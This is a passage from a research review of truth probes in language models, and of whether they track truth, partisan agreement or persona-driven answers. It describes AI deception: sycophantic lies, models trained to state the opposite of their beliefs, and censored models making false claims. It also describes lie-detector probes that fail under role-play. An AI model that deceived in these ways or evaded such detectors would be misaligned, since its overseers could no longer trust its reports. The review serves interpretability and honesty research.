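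Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with six smaller models and found a weaker effect. They also proposed a partial fix, which groups similar pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. In Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on the reviews from 53% to 77% when the prompts ended in random words, and from 56% to 77% when they included Alice's opinion. The grouping relies on the average of the two activations in each pair, so it catches distractions that are the same in both versions, such as a stray word. Partisan agreement reverses between "Yes" and "No", as truth does, so the fix would probably leave it in place. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge that it simulates for a character.

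In the experiment closest to politics, the task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. Half of the texts were about companies. Each prompt gave three worked examples with Alice's answers, then a final text without her answer. In the control version, she answered all three examples correctly. In the other version, she answered the two company examples incorrectly, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who wanted to avoid saying "Company". In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would be expected to give on company texts, while CCS stayed fairly accurate on other topics. Principal component analysis was accurate on both kinds of text.

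The effect is not robust. Farquhar and colleagues did not find it in either version of T5, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it in three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, no CCS probe consistently matched Alice's opinion, even though the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts from 96% to 39%. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference.

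Even in Chinchilla, the probes may not have tracked anything like a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film review experiment, a probe could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. The company experiment has a similar weakness, because the prompt states that Alice won't say "Company" in the next example. A probe that tracked the answer a reader would expect from the text would give the same results. Alice also doesn't believe her answers. She knows the text is about a company but refuses to say so, which makes her more like a partisan cheerleader than someone with a mistaken view.

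Farquhar and colleagues still expect more capable models to have features for what different people believe, because knowing what each political group thinks should help a model predict internet text, as it would help a person. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One reply is that there may be few enough of these features to list and check individually, though they doubt this.

### The dispute over negation

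Levinstein and Herrmann also had experimental evidence that probes learn something other than truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives ranges across three layers, and each figure is for the best of ten probes.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, trained on affirmative ones only | Negated statements, with more training data |
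|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. Although this data covered both the facts and the use of "not", the probes still did little better than guessing.

CCS was no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of being true of 97% and negated ones 4%, although only about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation, which the subtraction in step 3 should have prevented.

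Bao and colleagues replied that the problem may come from the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that capable models have a consistent truth direction, which simple probes can find.

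The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layer and two others near the end, while Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart, which was always in the first half of the model. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of layer.

In any case, the dispute is about whether probes track something other than truth or agreement. A probe that fails on negated statements can't be tracking truth or agreement, since almost everyone who accepts that the Earth orbits the Sun rejects the claim that it doesn't. A probe that handles negation correctly could still be tracking either one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because language models learn largely by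 imitating human text.

More recent work supports the idea that capability helps, within limits. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to state the opposite of beliefs that Cooney had verified in their written reasoning. He concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. His tests concern lying rather than agreement, but they show that a probe can do well in one setting and fail in another where the model was trained differently.

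### Could is not does

The identification argument shows that a probe could follow agreement while passing every test on uncontroversial facts, but not that any probe does. In the example with two features, giving truth twice the scale of agreement changes the score for a true claim that Democrats reject from −2.4 to +2.4, which raises the reading from 8% to 92%. The reading is 98% if the model doesn't encode agreement at all. If the model encodes only agreement, with no separate feature for truth, the reading is 2%, and no linear probe could do better.

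The argument also doesn't imply that a probe will favour either party. Republicans and Democrats both agree that Paris is in France, so a model might have a feature for each party's endorsement, and both features would match the labels throughout training. If truth and the two endorsements all have the same scale, the regularised probe gives them equal weights, and the endorsements cancel on a claim that divides the parties. If uncontroversial true statements score 4, a true claim that divides the parties scores 4/3, which is a probability of 79%, and a false one gets 21%, whichever party endorses it. The probe is underconfident on these claims but has no partisan bias.

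The probe is biased when one party's views are more prominent in the activations than the other's, perhaps because the training text is slanted. If the feature for Democratic endorsement has twice the scale of the features for truth and Republican endorsement, the probe gives 94% to a true claim that only Democrats endorse and 21% to one that only Republicans endorse. Researchers can't measure these scales with uncontroversial facts, because that requires statements on which truth and agreement differ. The easiest to find are nonpolitical misconceptions that many people believe.

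## What do probes do when truth and agreement part on non-political claims?

Researchers usually take popular misconceptions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories. Many of the questions invite a common mistake, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that these mistakes appear often in training text. The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the human baseline.

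The LessWrong forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* used TruthfulQA to check whether truth probes detect only how likely a text is. It trained about 1,500 linear probes on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers. It then compared each probe's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets with the accuracy of probes trained directly on those datasets. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of that accuracy, 94.6% tracked something beyond likelihood on TruthfulQA. Many of them still did worse than a prompt asking the model for calibrated answers.

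That result doesn't separate truth from common belief. In the comments, the author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate them, and Marks agreed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulty in its own experiments. A misconception famous enough to enter a benchmark has usually been debunked in print many times, so a probe could pass by tracking what well-informed people write. The benchmark also doesn't record how many people hold each belief, and a human score of 94% suggests that some of these misconceptions aren't very popular. According to *HalluLens*, some official answers are wrong or out of date. One reader of the post objected that the benchmark treats the claim that the CIA assassinated John F. Kennedy as simply false, though it is hard to disprove.

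*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) instead trained probes on TruthfulQA's own answers, which are labeled so that misconceptions count as false. It trained one probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between word positions. Many probes did no better than chance, but other heads contained usable information about which answers were true.

A sharper test would use statements for which researchers have measured public belief. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) uses 50 such statements from earlier surveys. When asked directly, the models endorsed fewer of the myths than people did. All 50 statements are false, so a probe that labeled everything false would get a perfect score, and a probe test would also need true statements that most people reject.

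### Falsehoods in the training text

Researchers can also separate truth from what the training text asserts by changing the text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models, either through extra training on documents asserting them or through the prompt. Probes trained on ordinary general knowledge then mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false.

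Whether that counts as a failure depends on the probe's purpose. If the extra training changed the model's beliefs, a probe meant to read those beliefs should give different readings too. But those readings would mislead someone who wants to know what is true. The experiment's training text is also more one-sided than the text on most political disputes, which contains both the claim and its denial.

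There is some evidence that belief and truth can have separate directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for falsehoods people believed in a past era was almost perpendicular to its truth probe.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests transfer across a wider range of cases, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. It begins with five types of truth:

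- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: judgements of whether an action is wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information.

A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. This is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems, because the last two types, fictional and ethical claims, also fit a direction for agreement. Frodo is fictional, so the label on a claim about him follows the book and what its readers say. The ethical labels follow what people generally recognise as right or wrong.

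The paper adds two datasets that break the usual pattern. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user. Ying, Ravfogel and their co-authors asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to match the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case where the same user preferred the model's original answer and the model gave it.

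In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and is followed by true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. Since the user now expects false statements, the paper labels those honest and the true ones lies.

| Training data | Test data | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 0.99 |
| The five types of truth, separately | Both datasets of lies | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | About 0.55 |
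| Reversed expectations | The five types of truth | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | About 0.28 |
| Four types, without ethics | Sycophantic lies | Llama 70B, base | 0.74 |
| Four types, without ethics | Sycophantic lies | Llama 70B, chat | 0.62 |
| Four types, without ethics | Sycophantic lies | Llama 8B, base | 0.74 |
| Four types, without ethics | Sycophantic lies | Llama 8B, chat | 0.59 |

In the sycophancy dataset, the model agrees with the user in both halves of every pair. A probe that tracked agreement with the user would therefore give both halves the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that tracked the model's original answer would have an AUROC close to 1. The actual AUROC is much closer to 0.5, but a probe that got no information from "the best answer is (D)" would also produce 0.5. Cases where the model contradicts the user would help distinguish these explanations.

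When expectations are reversed, the labels are reversed too, so a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for doing what the prompt asks should score close to 1. The probes' scores were close to neither. When a probe was trained on reversed labels and tested on ordinary statements, its AUROC was 0.28. It tended to rank false statements above true ones, which means it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

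The model switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and it switched less often when it was confident. The sycophancy dataset could therefore overrepresent questions on which the model had low confidence. Ying and co-authors tried to limit this problem by keeping only confident original answers, or only correct ones, and got similar results with each filter.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction

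A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The activations contained the information, but training on ordinary facts hadn't produced a direction that worked on all the datasets.

A general truth direction can exist even when a probe trained on one kind of text performs at chance on another. Suppose truth moves the activation along (1, 0) in factual statements and along (0, 1) in answers to a user. A probe trained on factual statements gets weights of (1, 0), so it separates true statements from false ones perfectly but does no better than chance on the answers. A probe with weights of (1, 1) would separate true from false in both.

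The example also shows why a joint probe's success on every domain is weak evidence that the model has a single concept of truth. The weights (1, 1) add two separate directions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a joint probe can combine many directions in this way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that this explains one of its results. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

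Another problem with calling the joint direction "truth" is that the training data includes reversed expectations, so the probe has to score true statements high after an ordinary prompt and low after the dishonest one. It therefore tracks honesty as the paper defines it for each context, not accuracy. The choice of labels would matter in the same way for political claims.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues for better training data using a controlled version of the identification problem, in which a probe might track either the truth or the answer that the model's instructions prescribe. Adding labelled examples on which the two disagree gave the probe an AUROC of 1.000 in the main model's final layer. The improved probe also had more training data, so the paper leaves a comparison with equal amounts of data for future work.

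Angles between probe directions can be misleading too. The directions for definitional and empirical truth are nearly perpendicular by the usual measure, yet transfer between them is almost perfect. The paper replaces that measure with

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close relationship is unsurprising, since probes with correlated scores tend to rank statements alike. But it weakens any argument that truth and past belief must be separate because their directions are nearly perpendicular.

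### What chat training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to act as an assistant. In the Llama models, this further training made probes trained on facts transfer less well to sycophantic lies. The same was true of the Qwen models, but only when the probe had a stronger penalty on large weights.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the results don't establish that it causes the behaviour. Researchers still have reason to test both versions of a model on contested claims, since a probe may behave differently in each. Even the base models reached only 0.74, so chat training can't account for the whole failure.

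Part of the difficulty may be that agreeing out of deference looks different inside the model from agreeing with a fact. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama 3 8B with opposite opinions on 25 topics. The model usually agreed with both sides on seven of them, including cats versus dogs and a common belief about sugar, but it rejected the wrong side on well-established facts.

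The activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with established facts occupied distinct regions. But when Buchan steered the model using the average difference between agreement and disagreement, agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on correct statements of established fact, from similar starting rates. A direction found by averaging can therefore mix deference with accuracy even when the activations distinguish them. Buchan tested only one small model.

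### Adding a third answer

None of these probes has a separate category for claims that are neither true nor false. A two-way probe gives one number, so anything that lowers the probability of "true" raises the probability of "false" by the same amount. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) points out that a score of 50% could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't tell. A researcher who checks only which side of 50% the score falls on will label every unsettled claim true or false.

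Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three states. A statement is true for the model if the model's knowledge supports it above some threshold, and false if it supports the negation above a threshold. If neither has enough support, the statement is "neither". Their method, called sAwMIL, works as follows:

1. Collect the activations for every token in a statement, because the informative token may not be the last one.
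2. For one of the three classes, train a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide gap between groups. Use it to find the most informative tokens in statements of that class.
3. Keep the highest-scoring tokens that come where the claim is completed, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label these positive and all other tokens negative.
4. Train a second support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.
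5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other two classes, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. Use a separate set of labelled statements to decide which answers are plausible enough to keep. If more than one answer remains, or none does, the probe abstains.

The last step, called conformal prediction, uses the formula

strangeness = [1 − (probability of this answer − highest probability of another answer)] / 2.

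If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the strangeness values are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method drops an answer if its value is unusually high compared with the correct answers' values in the separate set. With the settings in the paper, the remaining answers include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new statements resemble those in the separate set.

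Across 16 models and three datasets, the three-way probes classified statements substantially better than the two-way probes. The two-way probes often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false, even when they could abstain. But a plain three-class support vector machine did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token, so much of the gain may come from training on examples of the third class. sAwMIL did better than the support vector machine when the probes were applied to whole sentences or unfamiliar subjects.

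The "neither" examples are of limited use for this question because all 6,252 use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated the names from letter patterns and used databases, word lists and web searches to weed out real ones. They mention contested claims as another case that two-way probes can't represent, but they didn't test any.

Claims about an invented city and claims about an unsettled policy question are neither true nor false for different reasons. The model's training data contains nothing about Staakess, but it contains a great deal about whether the death penalty deters murder, much of it contradictory. A probe could classify the invented statements very accurately by learning to recognise unfamiliar names, but that would not lead it to put the death penalty claim in the same class. Value claims also use familiar words,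 and the transfer to ethical judgements suggests that probes may confidently classify them as true or false.

### What to expect on contested claims

A probe may do well on settled claims such as human-caused warming because the training text contains many corrections, which is also why probes can do well on misconceptions. Errors that the text repeats and seldom corrects are harder, and the implanted facts suggest that a probe will tend to follow the text on these.

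A probe with an AUROC near 0.5 on contested claims may have failed to transfer, so the score by itself wouldn't show partisan bias. A researcher could check by training another probe on some of the contested claims, labeled according to evidence and including errors from both parties, and testing it on the rest. If that probe works, the model's activations contained the information, and the original probe missed it because of its training set.

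Sycophancy is an imperfect model of partisan agreement because it involves a user who states a view in the conversation. A contested claim on its own has no such user, so any partisan signal must come from training. It is also harder to establish what the model knows about a contested claim. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds its sycophancy data only from facts that a model judges correctly, since a model that agrees with a false claim may not know it is false. On a contested claim, the same slant that affects the probe could also affect the model's answer in this check.

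Results on facts may not carry over to opinions either. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user who pushes back. Probes trained on factual disputes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on disputes of opinion in Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. Many political claims combine a fact with a judgement, so whether truth probes conflate accuracy with partisan agreement may depend on the model.

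Partisan beliefs also differ from misconceptions in that they come in bundles. Someone who thinks people use only 10% of their brains needn't hold any particular view about sugar. Farquhar and colleagues' reason for expecting models to track what groups believe therefore applies more strongly to parties than to people who believe assorted myths. A probe could classify every popular myth as false and still track agreement with a party.

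## What do truth probes say about partisan claims?

*Persona Perspectives*, the source of the voter fraud example, contains the most direct test. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial facts, instructed language models to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and applied the same probes to claims on which the two groups disagree. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings changed with the instruction. One probe's median reading for liberal-side claims was 98% under the liberal instruction and well below 50% under the conservative one. Its median of 86% with no instruction is harder to interpret.

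### Three probes and two personas

The training data came from the set of 9,192 Wikipedia statements that excludes controversial subjects. For each of 1,149 articles, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote four well-known facts and then changed a detail in each to make it false. One pair describes *2001: A Space Odyssey* first as a science fiction film and then as a romantic comedy. Kozlowski and colleagues set aside all 1,840 statements from 230 of the articles for testing.

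They trained three kinds of truth probe with an empty system prompt, the standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's message:

- The linear probe is a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers in the activation.
- The SAE probe is a logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
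- The word probe uses the model's activations for 13 hand-picked words, such as "accurate", "verified" and "mistaken". Fitting only decides how much each word counts.

A learned probe might pick up accidental differences in wording between the true and false statements. The word probe addresses this concern, but it doesn't solve the identification problem, because its weights still come from uncontroversial facts and because people also call a claim "accurate" when they agree with it.

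The contested set has 360 statements on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. The statements come in opposing pairs, one that liberals are expected to endorse and one that conservatives are expected to endorse. GPT-5-mini supplied these expectations. Kozlowski and colleagues describe them as hypotheses about endorsement, not ground truth, and did not check them against a survey.

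Each persona was a one-sentence instruction. The liberal one was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and the conservative one was the Republican equivalent. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to reply.

### Readings in Llama 3.1 8B

The three probes still worked on ordinary statements when the model had a persona. With no persona, they classified between 94% and 99% of the ordinary test statements correctly. Accuracy remained high under both personas, although the SAE probe's fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

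On liberal-side claims, the linear probe's median reading rose from 86% without a persona to 98% under the liberal persona, and the SAE probe's rose from 68% to 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes. Before the sigmoid is applied, the linear probe's median score rose from about 1.8 without a persona to 3.9 under the liberal persona, and fell below zero under the conservative one.

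Readings for conservative-side claims moved the opposite way and were much lower under the liberal persona than under the conservative one. But many of these claims still read as false under the conservative persona. The persona also had a limited effect on the model's replies. Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely denied that climate change is real.

In the opposing pairs, the persona moved the two sides' scores in opposite directions, so its effect depends on what the claim asserts. If the system prompt had shifted every activation by the same amount along the truth direction, scores on both sides would have risen or fallen together.

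Kozlowski and colleagues ran the same experiment on moral judgements. They trained probes on 8,000 first-person actions, such as telling a supervisor, truthfully or falsely, that one is sick. The probes classified about 99% of the test actions correctly. They then applied the probes to 300 contested actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions.

Without a persona, the moral probes rated nearly all the liberal-side actions acceptable. The conservative persona moved these ratings towards "unacceptable". For conservative-side actions, the three probes' median readings ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The conservative persona often failed to raise the median above 50% for conservative factual claims, possibly because some of those claims conflict with evidence the model has read many times, while a moral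 position has no such evidence against it.

### Partisan associations

The personas also changed how the model related words to one another. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on two axes, one from conservative to liberal and one from bad to good. Without a persona, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (0.79).

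To see whether these changes resemble real partisan writing, they trained simple word-association models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, using about 69 million tokens per side. They compared how pairs of axes relate to each other in the liberal and conservative versions. The differences between the two text-trained models correlated at 0.67 with the differences between the two personas in Llama 3.1 8B.

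A one-sentence instruction therefore gives the model some of the associations it might have learned from one side's text alone. This links personas to textual slant, but the link concerns words such as "strong" and "collective". Kozlowski and colleagues did not test whether the truth readings for particular claims follow what partisan text asserts.

### Other models and layers

They repeated the experiment with the linear and word probes in seven more chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To test whether a difference between personas could be due to chance, they swapped the persona labels for all of a topic's statements together, in all 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, and compared the results with the observed difference. This treats the data as 12 topics instead of 360 independent statements, which is sensible because the results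 for two claims about election fraud, for example, are probably correlated.

Only one statistically significant difference was opposite to the expected direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the linear probe gave conservative-side claims higher readings under the liberal persona than under the conservative one. Kozlowski and colleagues offer no explanation. The model's size might be a factor, but a single exception can't establish that.

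The gap between the personas' readings was close to zero in the early layers and appeared by 40% to 50% of the way through the models, or around layers 13 to 16 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Results from Poulis and colleagues suggest that probing an earlier layer to avoid the persona's influence wouldn't work. At layer 7, a direction that reverses between affirmative and negated sentences explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both explained about 10%. The second direction became dominant only in the middle layers, at roughly the depth where the persona gap appears. The early layers may therefore lack the gap only because they haven't yet computed whether the statement is true.

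### A shift between personas can't reflect evidence

When the probe's reading for a claim changes from one persona to the other, only the instruction has changed. The claim, the probe, the model's weights and the evidence about the 2020 election or the climate are all the same. Because the instruction contains no information about either subject, the shift must come from something other than new evidence.

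Part of the shift could come from how the model interprets the wording. A model playing a conservative might call a smaller amount of fraud "massive". That would make the shift more reasonable, but still not a response to evidence. Differences in interpretation are also unlikely to explain shifts on precisely worded claims.

This also happens outside politics. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer as characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. Playing such a character may change what the model in some sense believes, or only the reply it is preparing. Either could affect Kozlowski and colleagues' result, because they read the last token before the reply.

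The shift is also a poor measure of what actual Democrats and Republicans think. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) studies how language models, like people, exaggerate the positions of political parties. The instruction to answer as a conservative Republican may call up a stereotype, and without survey data there is no way to tell how much the readings reflect real partisan agreement rather than that stereotype.

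The shift also doesn't establish that a probe is biased when the model has no persona. A probe's readings could be accurate by default and still shift to match a political role when the prompt assigns one, so the default readings need separate evidence.

### A lean without a persona could be accurate

The 86% median alone doesn't show a liberal bias, because "liberal-side" records only which side is expected to endorse a claim, and some liberal-side claims are true. Climate change is one of the 12 topics, and the evidence has settled the main dispute about it. On opposing claims about whether human activity has warmed the climate, an unbiased probe that tracks the evidence would lean left, as would a biased probe that tracks Democrats' views.

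Kozlowski and colleagues don't name the minimum wage among their topics, but it shows how a probe's output should differ when the evidence is unsettled. A probe that tracks the evidence would assign about 50% both to the claim that a modest increase eliminates many jobs and to the claim that it eliminates almost none. A strong lean toward either claim would be a mistake, or at least show more confidence than the research supports.

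The median over a mixture of settled and unsettled claims can't show whether a probe tracks the evidence or Democratic opinion. Suppose 100 of the 180 liberal-side claims are true and settled, and the other 80 are unsettled. A probe that tracks the evidence gives 90% to the first group and 50% to the second, so its median is 90%, because more than half the claims get that score. A probe that tracks Democratic opinion and gives 90% to all 180 has the same median. The averages would differ (72% against 90%), but a researcher would need to know which claims were settled to see that the first probe was right.

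The wording of the claims could also create a partisan lean. "Massive voter fraud occurred" is easier to reject than "some people voted illegally", so a set with bold claims from one side and cautious claims from the other would favour the cautious side. A language model determined what each side would endorse, so how that model represents the two parties may also have affected the result.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends the accurate interpretation in general terms, arguing that a model optimised for truth may reject some partisan narratives and that positions which respect scientific facts are more often centrist or left-leaning. This argument is plausible for climate change and the 2020 election, but it doesn't explain a lean on unsettled questions. The claims about rent control and nuclear power also show that the evidence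 sometimes favours the right. Fulay and colleagues found a related lean in reward models, which score texts for use in training other models, even after training the reward models on factual data.

The lean in the moral readings is harder to defend as accurate, since evidence alone can't settle whether abortion is acceptable. But the choice of examples can affect this lean too. If the liberal-side actions included joining a labor union, a probe could rate that acceptable because few people on either side condemn it.

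### Political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts

A better test of the lean would use statements labeled separately for accuracy and political side. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came close to this with LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact statements. In their data, correctness was uncorrelated with whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing, so a probe that followed only the political side would predict correctness no better than chance.

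The experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt presented a statement, then claimed that the statement was factually correct, and the model could answer "True" or "False". The experiments tested several prompting methods and several kinds of probe, including CCS, principal component analysis and a probe trained only on the number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark.

Nearly all the methods matched the political labels better than the correctness labels, although the question in the prompt was about correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles, which combined the scores of many directions found by principal component analysis. When the question was instead whether the statement was left-wing, every method matched the political labels better, as it should.

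This is more direct evidence of a political confound than the 86% median, because accuracy can't explain it. But Canavan and colleagues oriented the CCS and principal component probes whichever way gave the higher AUROC, so these probes may have separated statements by political side without classifying either side's statements as true. The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't have this problem, because its labels fix the orientation.

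The model may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the claims. A politician's remark about a state budget often sounds left-wing or right-wing even to someone who has no idea whether the figure is correct. The same could be true for an 8-billion-parameter model that must answer without written reasoning. The probe would then track a claim's political side because no other relevant information was available, and a more knowledgeable model might do better.

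### Value claims

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether these methods express less confidence when a claim has no correct answer. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative value claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. An ideal method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the value claims scores in the middle. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they measured

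relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of M − mean of P)²],

where M stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on political claims. The result approaches 1 if all the political claims get about the same middling score. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have identical distributions.

No method without labels for these tasks reached 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that Var(P) is two-thirds of Var(M), so the political scores are about 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. The methods scored value claims as true or false almost as strongly as they scored sums as right or wrong.

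Some results were low because CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which separates the two averages and lowers the measure. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic and encouraged this. In a forum post about the work, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, they describe a clearer political failure, in which a prompting method, not a probe, ended up marking all the liberal answers correct. The method repeatedly gave the model its own earlier answers as examples, so a slight initial lean could have grown with each round.

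### Readings and the model's own answers

Kozlowski and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B about the contested claims directly. They phrased each claim as a question beginning "Is it true that", sampled ten replies, and had another model, Gemma 4 31B, rate whether each reply affirmed the claim, denied it or was ambivalent. In a second version, Llama had to answer yes or no. When given no persona, Llama tended to endorse the liberal-side claims and challenge the conservative-side ones, so its answers leaned the same way as the probes.

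The match between the probes' readings and the model's answers makes it less likely that the lean is a quirk of the probes, but it doesn't show that either the readings or the answers are accurate. If the readings on contested claims rise and fall with the answers, a researcher could learn much the same thing by asking the model instead.

Probes can be more useful when later training has taught a model to give false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two Qwen3 models from China that often make false statements about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

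Casademunt and colleagues applied the probes to the models' own answers to 90 questions on censored topics. The probes were built from 306 pairs of conversations on unrelated subjects. In each pair, the model's reply was the same, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. In the smaller model, the probes separated truthful answers from untruthful ones about as well as a prompt asking the model to check the answer. In the larger model, they did worse than the prompt.

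These probes detected falsehoods that the models had learned to tell for political reasons, so a probe doesn't have to follow the political line in a model's answers. The probes had a small advantage because Casademunt and colleagues chose the layer and the wording of the training instructions partly by checking results on ten other questions about censored topics.

The reference facts also came from an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini. A fact counted only if the model stated it in at least three of 20 replies, and a second company's model then checked each one. A probe that followed the most common account in the training text could have done just as well, because the text the models first learned from evidently still contained the account that later training suppressed. For American partisan claims, the training text contains plenty of both sides' accounts, and any slant may already be present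 before chat training begins.

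## Does a persona change what the model represents as true, or only what it is about to say?

Truth probes give many liberal-side claims low scores when a language model answers as a conservative, but score the same claims as true when it answers as a liberal. The persona may have changed what the model represents as true. Or the model may assess the claims exactly as before, and the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

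The difference matters to anyone looking for latent knowledge. If a persona changes only what the model is about to say, the model's original representation of what is true is still in the activations, and a better probe could find it. If the persona changes that representation too, even a better probe would find only the persona's view.

Uncontroversial training data can't separate these explanations, just as it can't separate truth from agreement, because a chat model without a persona answers correctly throughout. Suppose the activation holds two numbers. The first is +1 if the model represents the claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false. The second is +1 if the model is about to agree with the claim and −1 if it is about to disagree. If the probe gives each number a weight of 2, true statements in training score 4, a reading of 98%. If a persona makes the model agree with a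 claim it still represents as false, the score is −2 + 2 = 0, a reading of 50%. With a weight of 1 on the first number and 3 on the second, the training scores are the same, but this claim scores −1 + 3 = 2, a reading of 88%, even though the model still represents it as false.

Kozlowski and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the prompt, where they report that personas have their largest effect. When they instead averaged over all tokens outside the system prompt, the personas' word associations differed in nearly the same pattern, but by about half as much.

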